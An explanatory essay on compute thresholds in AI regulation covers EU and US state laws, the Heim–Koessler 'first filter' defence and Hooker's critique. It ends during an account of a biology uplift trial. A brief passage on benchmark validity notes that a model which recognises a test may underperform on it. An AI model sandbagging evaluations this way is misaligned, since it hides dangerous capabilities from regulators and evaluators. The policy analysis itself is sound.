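# Early AI Thresholds: Whether to Regulate on Crude Triggers or Wait for Validated Measures

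## Thresholds in AI rules and the choice between acting and waiting

A threshold in AI regulation is a value of some metric above which a developer takes on extra duties. Legislators have most often used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all put a compute threshold into statute, and President Biden put one into an executive order that President Trump later revoked. Compute is easy to count, but it is only a proxy for the danger the rules are meant to address, and nobody has shown that it tracks that danger closely. Policymakers therefore have to decide whether to attach duties to a crude number now or wait until researchers have developed and validated a better measure.

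Suppose a company in California is about to start a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations and asks its lawyers whether the state's AI safety statute covers it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has started to train a general-purpose model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. Its heavier duties fall on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. The lawyers can estimate the first number and look up the second before training starts. They cannot work out how dangerous the model will be, because there is no model to test yet. Even for finished models, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, judged estimates of risk to be highly unreliable. California's legislators took this timing into account by requiring the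 state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions each year, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check the answer.

### Counting training compute

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one basic arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Most of the laws also count integer operations. FLOP is a total, and people easily confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. Biden's order used both quantities in its reporting rules, with total operations for models and operations per second for computing clusters.

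Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a short calculation that shows how the two relate. An Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, can perform 312 teraFLOP per second, which is 3.12 × 10^14 operations. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running for a week performs:

3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 10,000 chips running for a year. Real training runs need more because chips rarely work at their peak speed. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^26 run costs about $70 million and a 10^25 run about $7 million. They assumed a chip rental price that they called optimistic, and they left out staff and all the experiments before the final run. They reported that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that pace holds,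 a tenfold gap between two thresholds equals about twenty months of growth in compute.

Rules and researchers differ on which computation should count towards a threshold. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training), then adjust it by fine-tuning on narrower data and by reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs earn rewards. California counts all of this. The EU's recital also includes the computation a developer spends on generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. The size of that addition can determine whether California's rule covers the company with the planned run of 9 × 10^25 operations. An extra 1 per cent leaves the company below the state's threshold, while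 an extra 14 per cent takes it over, to about 1.03 × 10^26. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the field had no standard way to measure training compute, though they thought the details mattered little while compute was quadrupling every year. That is true of the field as a whole, but less so for a developer near the threshold.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A rule can use a metric other than compute. Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds by the metric that defines them and by their function in regulation.

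A *compute threshold* is a set amount of training compute. Developers can forecast a model's training compute early and measure it cheaply, but it is such a rough proxy that Koessler and colleagues would use it only as an initial filter. The filter would select models for closer examination, perhaps with some precautionary security, but would not determine which safeguards they finally need.

A *capability threshold* is based on what a model can do, such as give real help to someone trying to acquire a biological weapon. Applying one requires a trained model and a set of tests, so it happens later and costs more. Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties specific capabilities to specific safety measures in this way. Capability is a better indicator of danger than compute, but it leaves out much of what determines harm,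 such as how many people want to misuse the model and how well prepared their targets are.

A *risk threshold* states how likely and how severe a harm may be before someone must act. Older industries have used them for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI risk threshold might limit how much a system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Risk thresholds are in principle the ideal basis for deciding on safeguards, since they address harm directly. But because current risk estimates are poor, Koessler and colleagues would mostly use them to help set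 capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first fix the acceptable risk, then map the pathways from a model's capabilities to the harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would pass the limit.

The vocabulary is not uniform. OpenAI's framework of 2023 used the term "risk thresholds" for what are capability thresholds on these definitions.

Senate Bill 53 combines several types of threshold. It uses compute to determine which developers it covers. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the capability thresholds they have set for themselves. The bill also defines catastrophic risk by severity, as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition's only indication of probability is the phrase "foreseeable and material",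 so it is not a risk threshold in the sense aviation engineers use.

### The thresholds in law

California's statute became a template for other states. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold and, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, also counts fine-tuning toward it. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning the act with California's. Illinois followed in July with Senate Bill 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of this kind and the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the law's dates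 and penalties, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains how it relates to California's.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological-sequence data | Notify the government of training; report how the model is secured; share results of adversarial testing | Revoked January 20, 2025 | Heim and Koessler; Pistillo and colleagues |
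| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | In force | Heim and Koessler |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations | All covered developers: publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents. Above $500 million revenue: also publish and follow a safety framework; send risk summaries to the state | In force | California Legislature |
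| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 operations | Incident reports; above $500 million revenue, published safety protocols | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Davis Polk; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 operations | Transparency, safety and reporting duties on the Californian model; above $500 million revenue, a yearly independent audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | Latham & Watkins; Crowell & Moring |

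The European threshold is ten times lower than the American ones and carries heavier duties. Crossing it creates a presumption of "systemic risk", which the provider can try to rebut. Most of the AI Act, however, does not depend on compute. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes rules based on how a system is used, such as for credit scoring or marking exams, along with nine bans. An amending package, the AI Omnibus, added the ninth ban, which covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and takes effect in December 2026.

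The American statutes mainly require disclosure, but their deadlines and penalties differ. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. California caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. New York had planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million, the same as in Illinois. The amendments also replaced a compute-based test for who counts as a large developer with the $500 million revenue test.

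All three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based. The laws currently cover few companies. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

No federal compute threshold is in force. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on December 2 that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. The proposal closest to setting a federal threshold is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Its threshold is again 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk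 transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws. An outline that Trahan released on November 19 would let more protective state laws stand. Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it still unclear what form AI legislation would take.

Biden's 2023 order set a threshold of 10^26, and California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same number. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that a Utah bill that died in the state senate in 2026 used it too. The order is no longer in force, but the number is now law in three states. Senate Bill 53 does not explain why the threshold should be 10^26 rather than, say, 3 × 10^25.

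### The Collingridge dilemma and three courses of action

Regulators faced this problem with earlier technologies, and David Collingridge described it in general terms in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily steer a young technology but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For AI, regulators lack a trustworthy measure of what a model could do in the wrong hands or out of control. A model may also become entrenched quickly, as businesses build on it or copies of it spread. The dilemma applies to the rules themselves too, because a threshold that legislators choose early may be hard to change later.

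One common answer is precaution. Under the mild form that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stricter form would keep a technology off the market until its makers had proved it harmless. None of the statutes in the table goes nearly that far. In California, a company that crosses 10^26 operations may still train and sell its model, but it has to publish and report. Collingridge himself preferred trial and error, meaning small, flexible steps that people can reverse, so that they learn fast while mistakes still do little harm. His preference does not settle whether to adopt a compute threshold, since a light reporting duty could count as such a step if legislators really can withdraw or change it.

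For a government that takes the danger seriously and lacks a good measure of it, there are broadly three courses.

One option is to regulate now with a crude trigger. Legislators choose a compute value, attach duties to it, and accept that the rule will burden developers of some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. California's legislators acknowledged the risk of missing dangerous models in Senate Bill 53, where they found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. The advantage of this approach is that a company planning a training run can tell in advance whether the rule will apply, though the answer depends on its estimate of the compute it will use for fine-tuning.

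One option is to impose no special duties until researchers have validated a measure, which means showing that a test gives repeatable results, captures the capability it names, predicts harm outside the laboratory and resists gaming. Until then, companies may train models as they like. Tort and criminal law still apply to the harm a model causes, however much compute was used to train it, but courts act after the damage, so they are poorly suited to the mass-casualty events that the statutes address.

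A government can **build capacity first and impose few duties**. It hires technical staff, arranges access to models, runs its own tests and gathers data, relying largely on voluntary cooperation while it learns. Officials might ask to examine a company's model, and the company could decline. Crowell & Moring describe a federal executive order that comes close to this approach. It sets up a voluntary regime for "frontier models" and leaves the director of the National Security Agency, rather than a legislature, to decide how much training compute brings a model within it. Even a voluntary programme needs some way to choose which models to examine, and this one again uses compute.

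Actual rules do not fit neatly into these courses. California's Senate Bill 53 uses a crude trigger, but it mostly requires developers to provide information, which a government building up its expertise would want anyway. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and triggers a duty to mitigate systemic risks. An error in California's threshold means that a developer files unnecessary paperwork or the state misses some reports, while an error in the EU's can also change how a company builds and releases its model.

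## Training compute as a first filter, not a measure of risk

Most defenders of compute thresholds concede that training compute is a poor measure of danger, but argue that it only has to pick out the models worth a closer look. Heim and Koessler made the fullest version of this defence in 2024. They argued that compute should determine which models regulators and developers examine, but not which safeguards a model ultimately needs. The defence depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, and on whether legislators attach only light duties to the models above it.

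### Six features of training compute

Heim and Koessler list six features that make compute useful to a regulator. The most important, and by their account perhaps the most controversial, is that compute tracks risk. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm because people can misuse them for worse things and because more people rely on them.

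Compute is also easy to measure. A developer can calculate it as a single number from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from records of hardware use. Data quality, by contrast, has many dimensions, and a benchmark (a standard test of what models can do) may soon go out of date.

Heim and Koessler also think that compute is hard to game. A developer who trains the same design with less compute gets a weaker model, but one who needs a lower score on a particular benchmark might get it without making the model much less useful. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler consider ordinary progress, not evasion. That distinction is of limited use to a regulator, because a dangerous model below the threshold is just as dangerous if nobody meant to avoid the rule.

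Developers can also estimate training compute before a run begins, because a large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and companies plan it closely. A regulator can then ask for precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, while training is still under way. Outsiders can check the figure too, because companies that rent out computing power can see how much a customer used without learning anything about the model's architecture or data.

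Lastly, compute tracks cost, so a compute threshold spares startups and university laboratories. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. According to figures Heim and Koessler cite, the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of a $70 million training run would fall to $7 million in about seven years.

### From compute to loss, capability and risk

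The claim that compute tracks risk is a chain of three claims. The first, and the best supported, is that compute predicts a model's *loss*, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the data. For a language model, loss is roughly how badly it guesses the next piece of text. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, in which loss falls as compute grows.

The step from loss to capability is less regular. Models with lower loss usually perform better on practical tasks, but on some tasks performance fell as models grew, and it recovered with further growth on only some of those. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly, though this can depend on how finely testers measure them. The step from capability to risk depends on things outside the model, such as the number of would-be attackers and whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. Heim and Koessler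 conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly imperfect links add up. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between compute and loss (ignoring the minus sign), 0.8 between loss and capability, and 0.6 between capability and risk. In a linear chain, where each quantity depends only on the one before it plus unrelated noise, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the links:

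0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43

Compute would account for about 19 per cent of the variation in risk, which is the square of its correlation with risk. Even a perfect test of capability would have a correlation of only 0.6 and account for 36 per cent, because it could not remove the uncertainty about attackers and defences.

A correlation of 0.43 does not by itself rule out using training compute as a filter. Correlation describes the whole population of models, most of which may be small and harmless. A filter can work despite a weak correlation if nearly all the dangerous models lie above the threshold. Even a strong correlation doesn't guarantee this, since a few of the most dangerous models may still fall below. Heim and Koessler accept that the scaling laws are observations about the past and might stop holding, for instance if developers move away from today's training methods. They expect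 any such change to be gradual, which would give regulators time to notice.

### Cheap duties for a crude proxy

Because training compute is a crude proxy for risk, Heim and Koessler argue that it should trigger less burdensome and less decisive duties than a better proxy could. Other things being equal, stricter duties also call for a higher threshold. Crossing a compute threshold may therefore require a developer to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should then determine the safeguards. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautions from the start, such as stronger security, provided that the developer can drop them if the model turns out not to need them.

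They make an exception for a threshold so high that only a few rich companies would cross it, in which case compute could determine strict duties directly. Their example is a rule that the largest providers of computing power must check who their customers are. This exception is slightly at odds with the rest of the argument, because rich companies can more easily afford unnecessary duties, but their wealth doesn't make those duties better targeted at risk.

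Regulators use similar filters elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and investigates further only if it does. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. Both numbers are more directly related to the possible harm than training compute is, because the contaminant itself poisons wildlife and the user count measures how many people a platform could affect.

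Heim and Koessler would also keep compute out of most AI law. They argue that rules against discrimination in hiring should depend on how people use a system, and that rules on copyright and privacy should cover general-purpose models of every size.

### A worked screening example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers release 1,000 models in a year and 20 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 76 models, 16 of them dangerous and 60 harmless. Evaluators then give those 76 a test that is right 90 per cent of the time for both dangerous and harmless models. They flag about 14 dangerous models (16 × 0.9 = 14.4) and 6 harmless ones (60 × 0.1).

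The table compares this with three other schemes. In one, a lower threshold selects 19 dangerous models and 300 harmless ones before the evaluation.

| Scheme | Evaluations | Dangerous models found | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then evaluation | 76 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Lower filter, then evaluation | 319 | 17.1 | 2.9 | 30 |
| Evaluation of every model | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 98 |
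| Filter alone | 0 | 16 | 4 | 60 |

Evaluating every model produces 116 alarms, of which 98 are false. If the original filter first selects which models to evaluate, about 14 of 20 alarms are correct. The test is no better, but 21 per cent of the selected models are dangerous, compared with 2 per cent of all models, so a larger share of the alarms are correct.

The filter alone finds 16 dangerous models, slightly more than the filter followed by an imperfect test, but it also treats 60 harmless models as dangerous. A law that attaches permanent safeguards directly to the compute number has this effect.

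A second stage can correct the first stage's false positives but not its false negatives. Adding the evaluation clears 54 of those 60 harmless models, but it misses the four dangerous models that the filter left out, because nobody tests them. Even a perfect test would find only 16 of the 20 dangerous models. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute, so that only 8 of the 20 crossed the compute threshold, a perfect test would find only those 8.

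Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the months after California's governor vetoed Senate Bill 1047, defends a two-stage system of this kind. Regulators would have every model above the compute threshold tested for dangerous capabilities, restrict models only on the basis of the results, and raise the threshold if a whole generation of models proved harmless. The article grants that testing every new model might catch some dangerous ones that the threshold would miss, but argues that it would require thousands of pointless evaluations and ruin many startups.

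Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous models fall below the compute threshold and how much harm they could do. In the invented example, testing the 924 models that the original filter leaves out would find an additional 3.6 dangerous models, or one for every 257 evaluations. Those evaluations would be worth doing if the dangerous models could give serious help with a biological weapon, but not if they were only slightly better phishing tools.

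### Hooker's objections

The best-known critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), came out the same year. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She disputed how well compute predicts risk, but she agreed with Heim and Koessler about some of its advantages: the number of operations does not change with the hardware, and cloud companies might be able to infer it.

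Much of Hooker's evidence is about small models that overtook large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. She credits better data, better fine-tuning and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

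This shows that size is a bad guide to capability when the models come from different years and developers. It is weaker evidence about the legal thresholds, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model with a long training run can use more compute than a larger model. Also, Heim and Koessler named GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and two Inflection models in July 2024 as having crossed 10^25, by official report or by estimate, and neither Llama-3 8B nor Falcon 180B was on their list. Transformer replies that, among the most advanced language models, the leaders had consistently been those with the most training compute.

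If that pattern holds, a compute filter can catch the first model with a new dangerous capability. It is harder to catch the models that reach the same capability a year or two later with less training compute. Hooker's leaderboard evidence is directly relevant to that problem, which the Transformer article deliberately does not address.

Hooker's next objection is that training compute barely reflects the source of much of a model's ability today. Developers can have a finished model write out its reasoning, produce many answers and keep the best, or search a database before it replies. These methods use inference compute, the computation a model performs each time it runs. Heim and Koessler accept an estimate that enhancements after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They suggest that regulators base the threshold on the enhanced product,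 such as ChatGPT, and perhaps add a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements. That margin would be too small if those improvements were worth a factor of twenty. They thought it unlikely, however, that enhancements would let a model catch up with one trained on orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some enhancements work better on larger models.

Two years later, thresholds still did not capture inference, among other things, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Transformer suggests counting the compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning, as California's statute now does, or even inference compute. Inference is harder to count because it has no fixed total, since a customer can run the same model for a second or for a week.

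Hooker also doubts that anyone can say where a threshold belongs. Scaling laws predict loss, but a legislator needs to know how much compute makes a model seriously useful to, say, a terrorist. Forecasts of particular abilities have a mixed record. Performance at writing code has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic, and many of the studies used fewer than 100 models. She points out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a nearby number.

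A compute threshold used as a first filter needs less proof than one used to measure risk, but its level still needs a justification. Heim and Koessler offer one based on the most advanced models of mid-2024, which were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^25 covered models that already showed some warning signs, while a threshold of 10^26 covered only future models, whose abilities nobody could yet predict. This is a sensible way to choose a rough range, but it doesn't justify setting the threshold at exactly a power of ten.

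Some of Hooker's complaints are about how to count training compute. A "mixture of experts" model passes each input to a few of its many specialised parts, and the rules did not make clear whether a developer had to count the training of every part or only the active ones. Hooker would count them all. The rules also did not explain how to treat a product that chains several models together.

Developers could also avoid the lower threshold in Biden's order, 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, by keeping that data below half of the total. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded 10^23 by a factor of six without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. Heim and Koessler were unsure about this threshold because researchers know less about scaling in biology and data quality matters more there. Specialised biological tools also need about a hundred times less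 compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers.

The reply that compute is only a first filter answers some of these objections. Hooker notes that two models with equal training compute get equal treatment even if only one has had safety training. That hardly matters in a two-stage system, because the evaluators would find the difference. The reply also answers the complaint that thresholds capture harmless models, as long as a second stage exists and can release them. It doesn't address the concern that dangerous models will fall below the threshold. Heim and Koessler fault Hooker's essay for lacking nuance about what thresholds are for. They have a point about harmless large models, but her warning about capable small models applies regardless of the thresholds' purpose.

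Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 per cent, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. The number of models to examine would be predictable, which would help new government institutes build their skills, and regulators could rank biological models separately from general ones. But a developer could not know before training whether its model would be examined, because that would depend on other developers' models and on test results that do not exist yet. A fixed percentage would also select some models even if none was dangerous that year, and could miss many dangerous ones if there were a lot of them.

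Cohere, Hooker's employer, drew policy advice from her essay. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), published by Cohere, warns that developers may game the threshold, that scrutiny may fall on the wrong models, and that safety staff may neglect present-day harms while they prepare for future ones. Cohere has a stake in the debate because it would be subject to such rules. The worry about staff time is still reasonable, and calling compute a filter does not resolve it, because people who evaluate very large models cannot spend the same hours on biased hiring software. Transformer responds that bias and non-consensual sexual imagery need their own rules, and that compute thresholds address risks that have not yet appeared.

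### Regulating by context instead

Another criticism focuses on how people use AI. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) draw an analogy with cars. Small Fiats driven at 90 mph by inexperienced teenagers are more dangerous than heavier, more powerful Ford F-150 pickups driven at 10 mph by careful adults. Similarly, a small AI system in a sensitive setting can do more damage than a huge one that stays in the laboratory. Bias, false answers and disinformation all arise in models far below the thresholds.

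Frazier and Reddie would look at a model's intended use and at whether its training data suits that use. A model trained mostly on records from North American hospitals may perform badly in a rural African clinic, however much compute went into it. Developers would disclose where their data came from, what it covers and how old it is. Either the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation or an industry body like the one that assigns age ratings to video games would then rate models for particular uses. Frazier and Reddie also fear side effects from compute rules, such as companies moving their training runs to countries with laxer rules.

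For an AI system with a known purpose, this approach is better than counting operations, and the EU already takes it for many uses. The AI Act uses "high-risk" for certain uses, such as credit scoring, and "systemic risk" for models above the compute threshold, though Frazier and Reddie describe the compute-based class as "high-risk".

Context is less useful against the harms that compute thresholds target. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and if someone uses it to plan an attack, the context becomes known too late. Training data might give some warning, for example by showing that a model was trained on a lot of virology, but Frazier and Reddie admit that developers may be reluctant to disclose it. Their car analogy also supports thresholds based on size, since drivers of heavy trucks need a different licence from drivers of small cars, wherever they plan to drive.

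They write that compute should not be the main basis of regulation but may be a useful trigger for closer scrutiny of a model's data and uses. Heim and Koessler propose something close to this, so the two sides disagree mostly about what should happen at the second stage.

### Who accepts the filter role

Koessler and colleagues also want compute only as a filter, but this is not independent support, since Leonie Koessler co-wrote both papers.

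The experts whom Governor Newsom asked for advice in September 2024 endorsed this approach more reluctantly. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say that compute should not be used alone and that, if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an easy first screen. They compare it with properties of the developer, test results for the model, and effects after release, such as the number of users. Test results and effects are closer to what a regulator cares about, but they arrive later, and it is not yet clear which risk evaluations can be trusted. The report also lists reasons why compute may be becoming a worse proxy, including the shift of computation from training to inference and the difficulty of accounting for compute when models are distilled.

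The report gives even less support to generic measures of company size, because small firms can build influential models. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. California's legislators nevertheless combined compute with revenue in Senate Bill 53. A developer with revenue of $400 million and a model trained using more than 10^26 operations has to report on the model but does not have to publish a safety framework. The revenue threshold is a second filter that can miss dangerous models for reasons unrelated to compute.

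*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence of expert opinion. In autumn 2024 it invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. They widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. They disagreed about almost everything else to do with compute, and no statement in the survey divided them more than the proposal to define some thresholds by it.

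Support for using compute thresholds to identify systems for further scrutiny differed by employer. On the survey's scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), respondents outside the private sector averaged 0.79, while those in the private sector averaged −0.17. The private-sector average is a rough figure because it comes from only about a fifth of the sample, and it is closer to indifference than to opposition. Still, it is a reason not to describe the filter role as settled among experts.

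Of the 45 participants in a public consultation alongside the survey, 26 wanted compute thresholds only in combination with other kinds, three thought compute was sufficient by itself, and four strongly opposed using it. Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey did not cover whether thresholds were a good idea, and that its questions may have suggested they were. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the paper with Koessler, so several of the works that favour using compute as a first filter come from the same small group of authors.

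### How far the law kept to the role

Biden's executive order largely used training compute as a first filter. The only duties it set for large models were reporting duties. As Heim and Koessler read the order, it did not require companies to run adversarial tests or secure their models, though a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold. None of the duties that Heim and Koessler describe depended on test results, so the order gathered information for a second stage without creating one.

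California's statute resembles the order in this respect. It has a second stage, but large developers run it by setting their own capability thresholds.

The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded that May, used compute to trigger a heavier duty than reporting. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) records its threshold as 10^26, the same number as in the executive order. An export control restricts who may receive a technology abroad, and a company that needs permission to export cannot simply file a report and proceed. Under the matching rule, this much heavier duty called for a higher threshold or a better proxy. A defender of the Framework could not have answered critics by saying that compute was only a filter, because the threshold determined which models the restrictions covered,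 whether or not a model had shown any dangerous ability.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act defines models with systemic risk mainly by their "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk and mitigate those risks, among other duties.

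Suppose a company trains a general-purpose chatbot using 2 × 10^25 operations, and the model turns out far weaker than the most advanced ones. Under a pure filter, the company would have the model tested, and only a bad result would lead to further safeguards. Under the EU's presumption, the duties apply unless the company shows that they should not, and a small company may find that complying costs less than arguing. Heim and Koessler still regard the Act as mostly consistent with the filter role, because they think codes of practice can and should adjust the duty to mitigate to each model's test results. On that reading, the EU has a second stage after the compute filter, but only if the codes make those adjustments and the Commission accepts good rebuttals.

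The EU can also reach models below the compute threshold, which was not possible in the screening example. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its number of parameters, its test results and its reach, one marker of which is having 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* argues that a developer that uses distillation, training a nearly equal model from a large one with fewer than 10^25 operations, may not escape classification, because the Act also allows officials to rely on benchmarks. These routes answer the objection about missed models to the extent that officials or scientists look for models below the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that compute remains the most concretely defined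 criterion for classification, and so probably the most important one in the near term.

Legislators cannot fully control how others use a compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues point out that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a proxy for a system's risk under existing law, even without a formal threshold. If a statute sets a threshold of 10^26 operations only to identify models that need a closer look, a judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could still conclude that any model above it was known to be dangerous.

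## What a validated measure would be, and how far off it is

A compute filter is only useful if a good test follows it. The screening example assumed an evaluation that is right 90 per cent of the time, but evaluations of dangerous capabilities have no known error rate. To calculate one, evaluators would need to know which models are dangerous, which is what they run the test to find out. Researchers can only gather indirect evidence for trusting a test, by showing that its results are repeatable, that it measures the intended capability (construct validity), that its scores predict harm outside the test (predictive validity), and that developers and models cannot easily game it.

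### Four tests for a virology benchmark

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading language models outperform experts on biology benchmarks. A legislator might want to require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of questions written by experts.

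Repeatability means that the same model would get about the same score again, including on a different set of equally hard questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 45 per cent of 300 questions correctly. The standard error, a measure of how far luck in the choice of questions could move the score, is:

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.029

The 95 per cent interval runs from about 39 to 51 per cent, so the evaluators could not be confident that the model belongs below the threshold. Changes in the prompt, the tools or the number of attempts would add uncertainty.

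Construct validity requires the score to reflect the ability to help someone make a virus, not just knowledge of virology. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks like this one cover facts and short tasks on a screen, while laboratory work also takes manual skill. The questions are also written in an expert's technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

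Predictive validity is the hardest kind to establish, because nobody can wait for a series of attacks and compare them with the scores. Researchers have to measure a substitute, such as whether people with access to a model do better at harmless laboratory work than people without it.

Developers usually want high benchmark scores, and a score rises if the questions leak into the training data. But if a high score triggers a burdensome duty, a developer has a reason to want a low one. It could train the model to fail exam-style virology questions but still give the same knowledge to anyone who asks differently. A model that recognises the test might also underperform without any instruction from its developer.

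### From written answers to laboratory work

Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial that comes close to directly testing predictive validity. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no experience of laboratory biology. They gave 77 participants access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had internet access but no language models.

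The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks represented the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The staff gave them goals but no protocols, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

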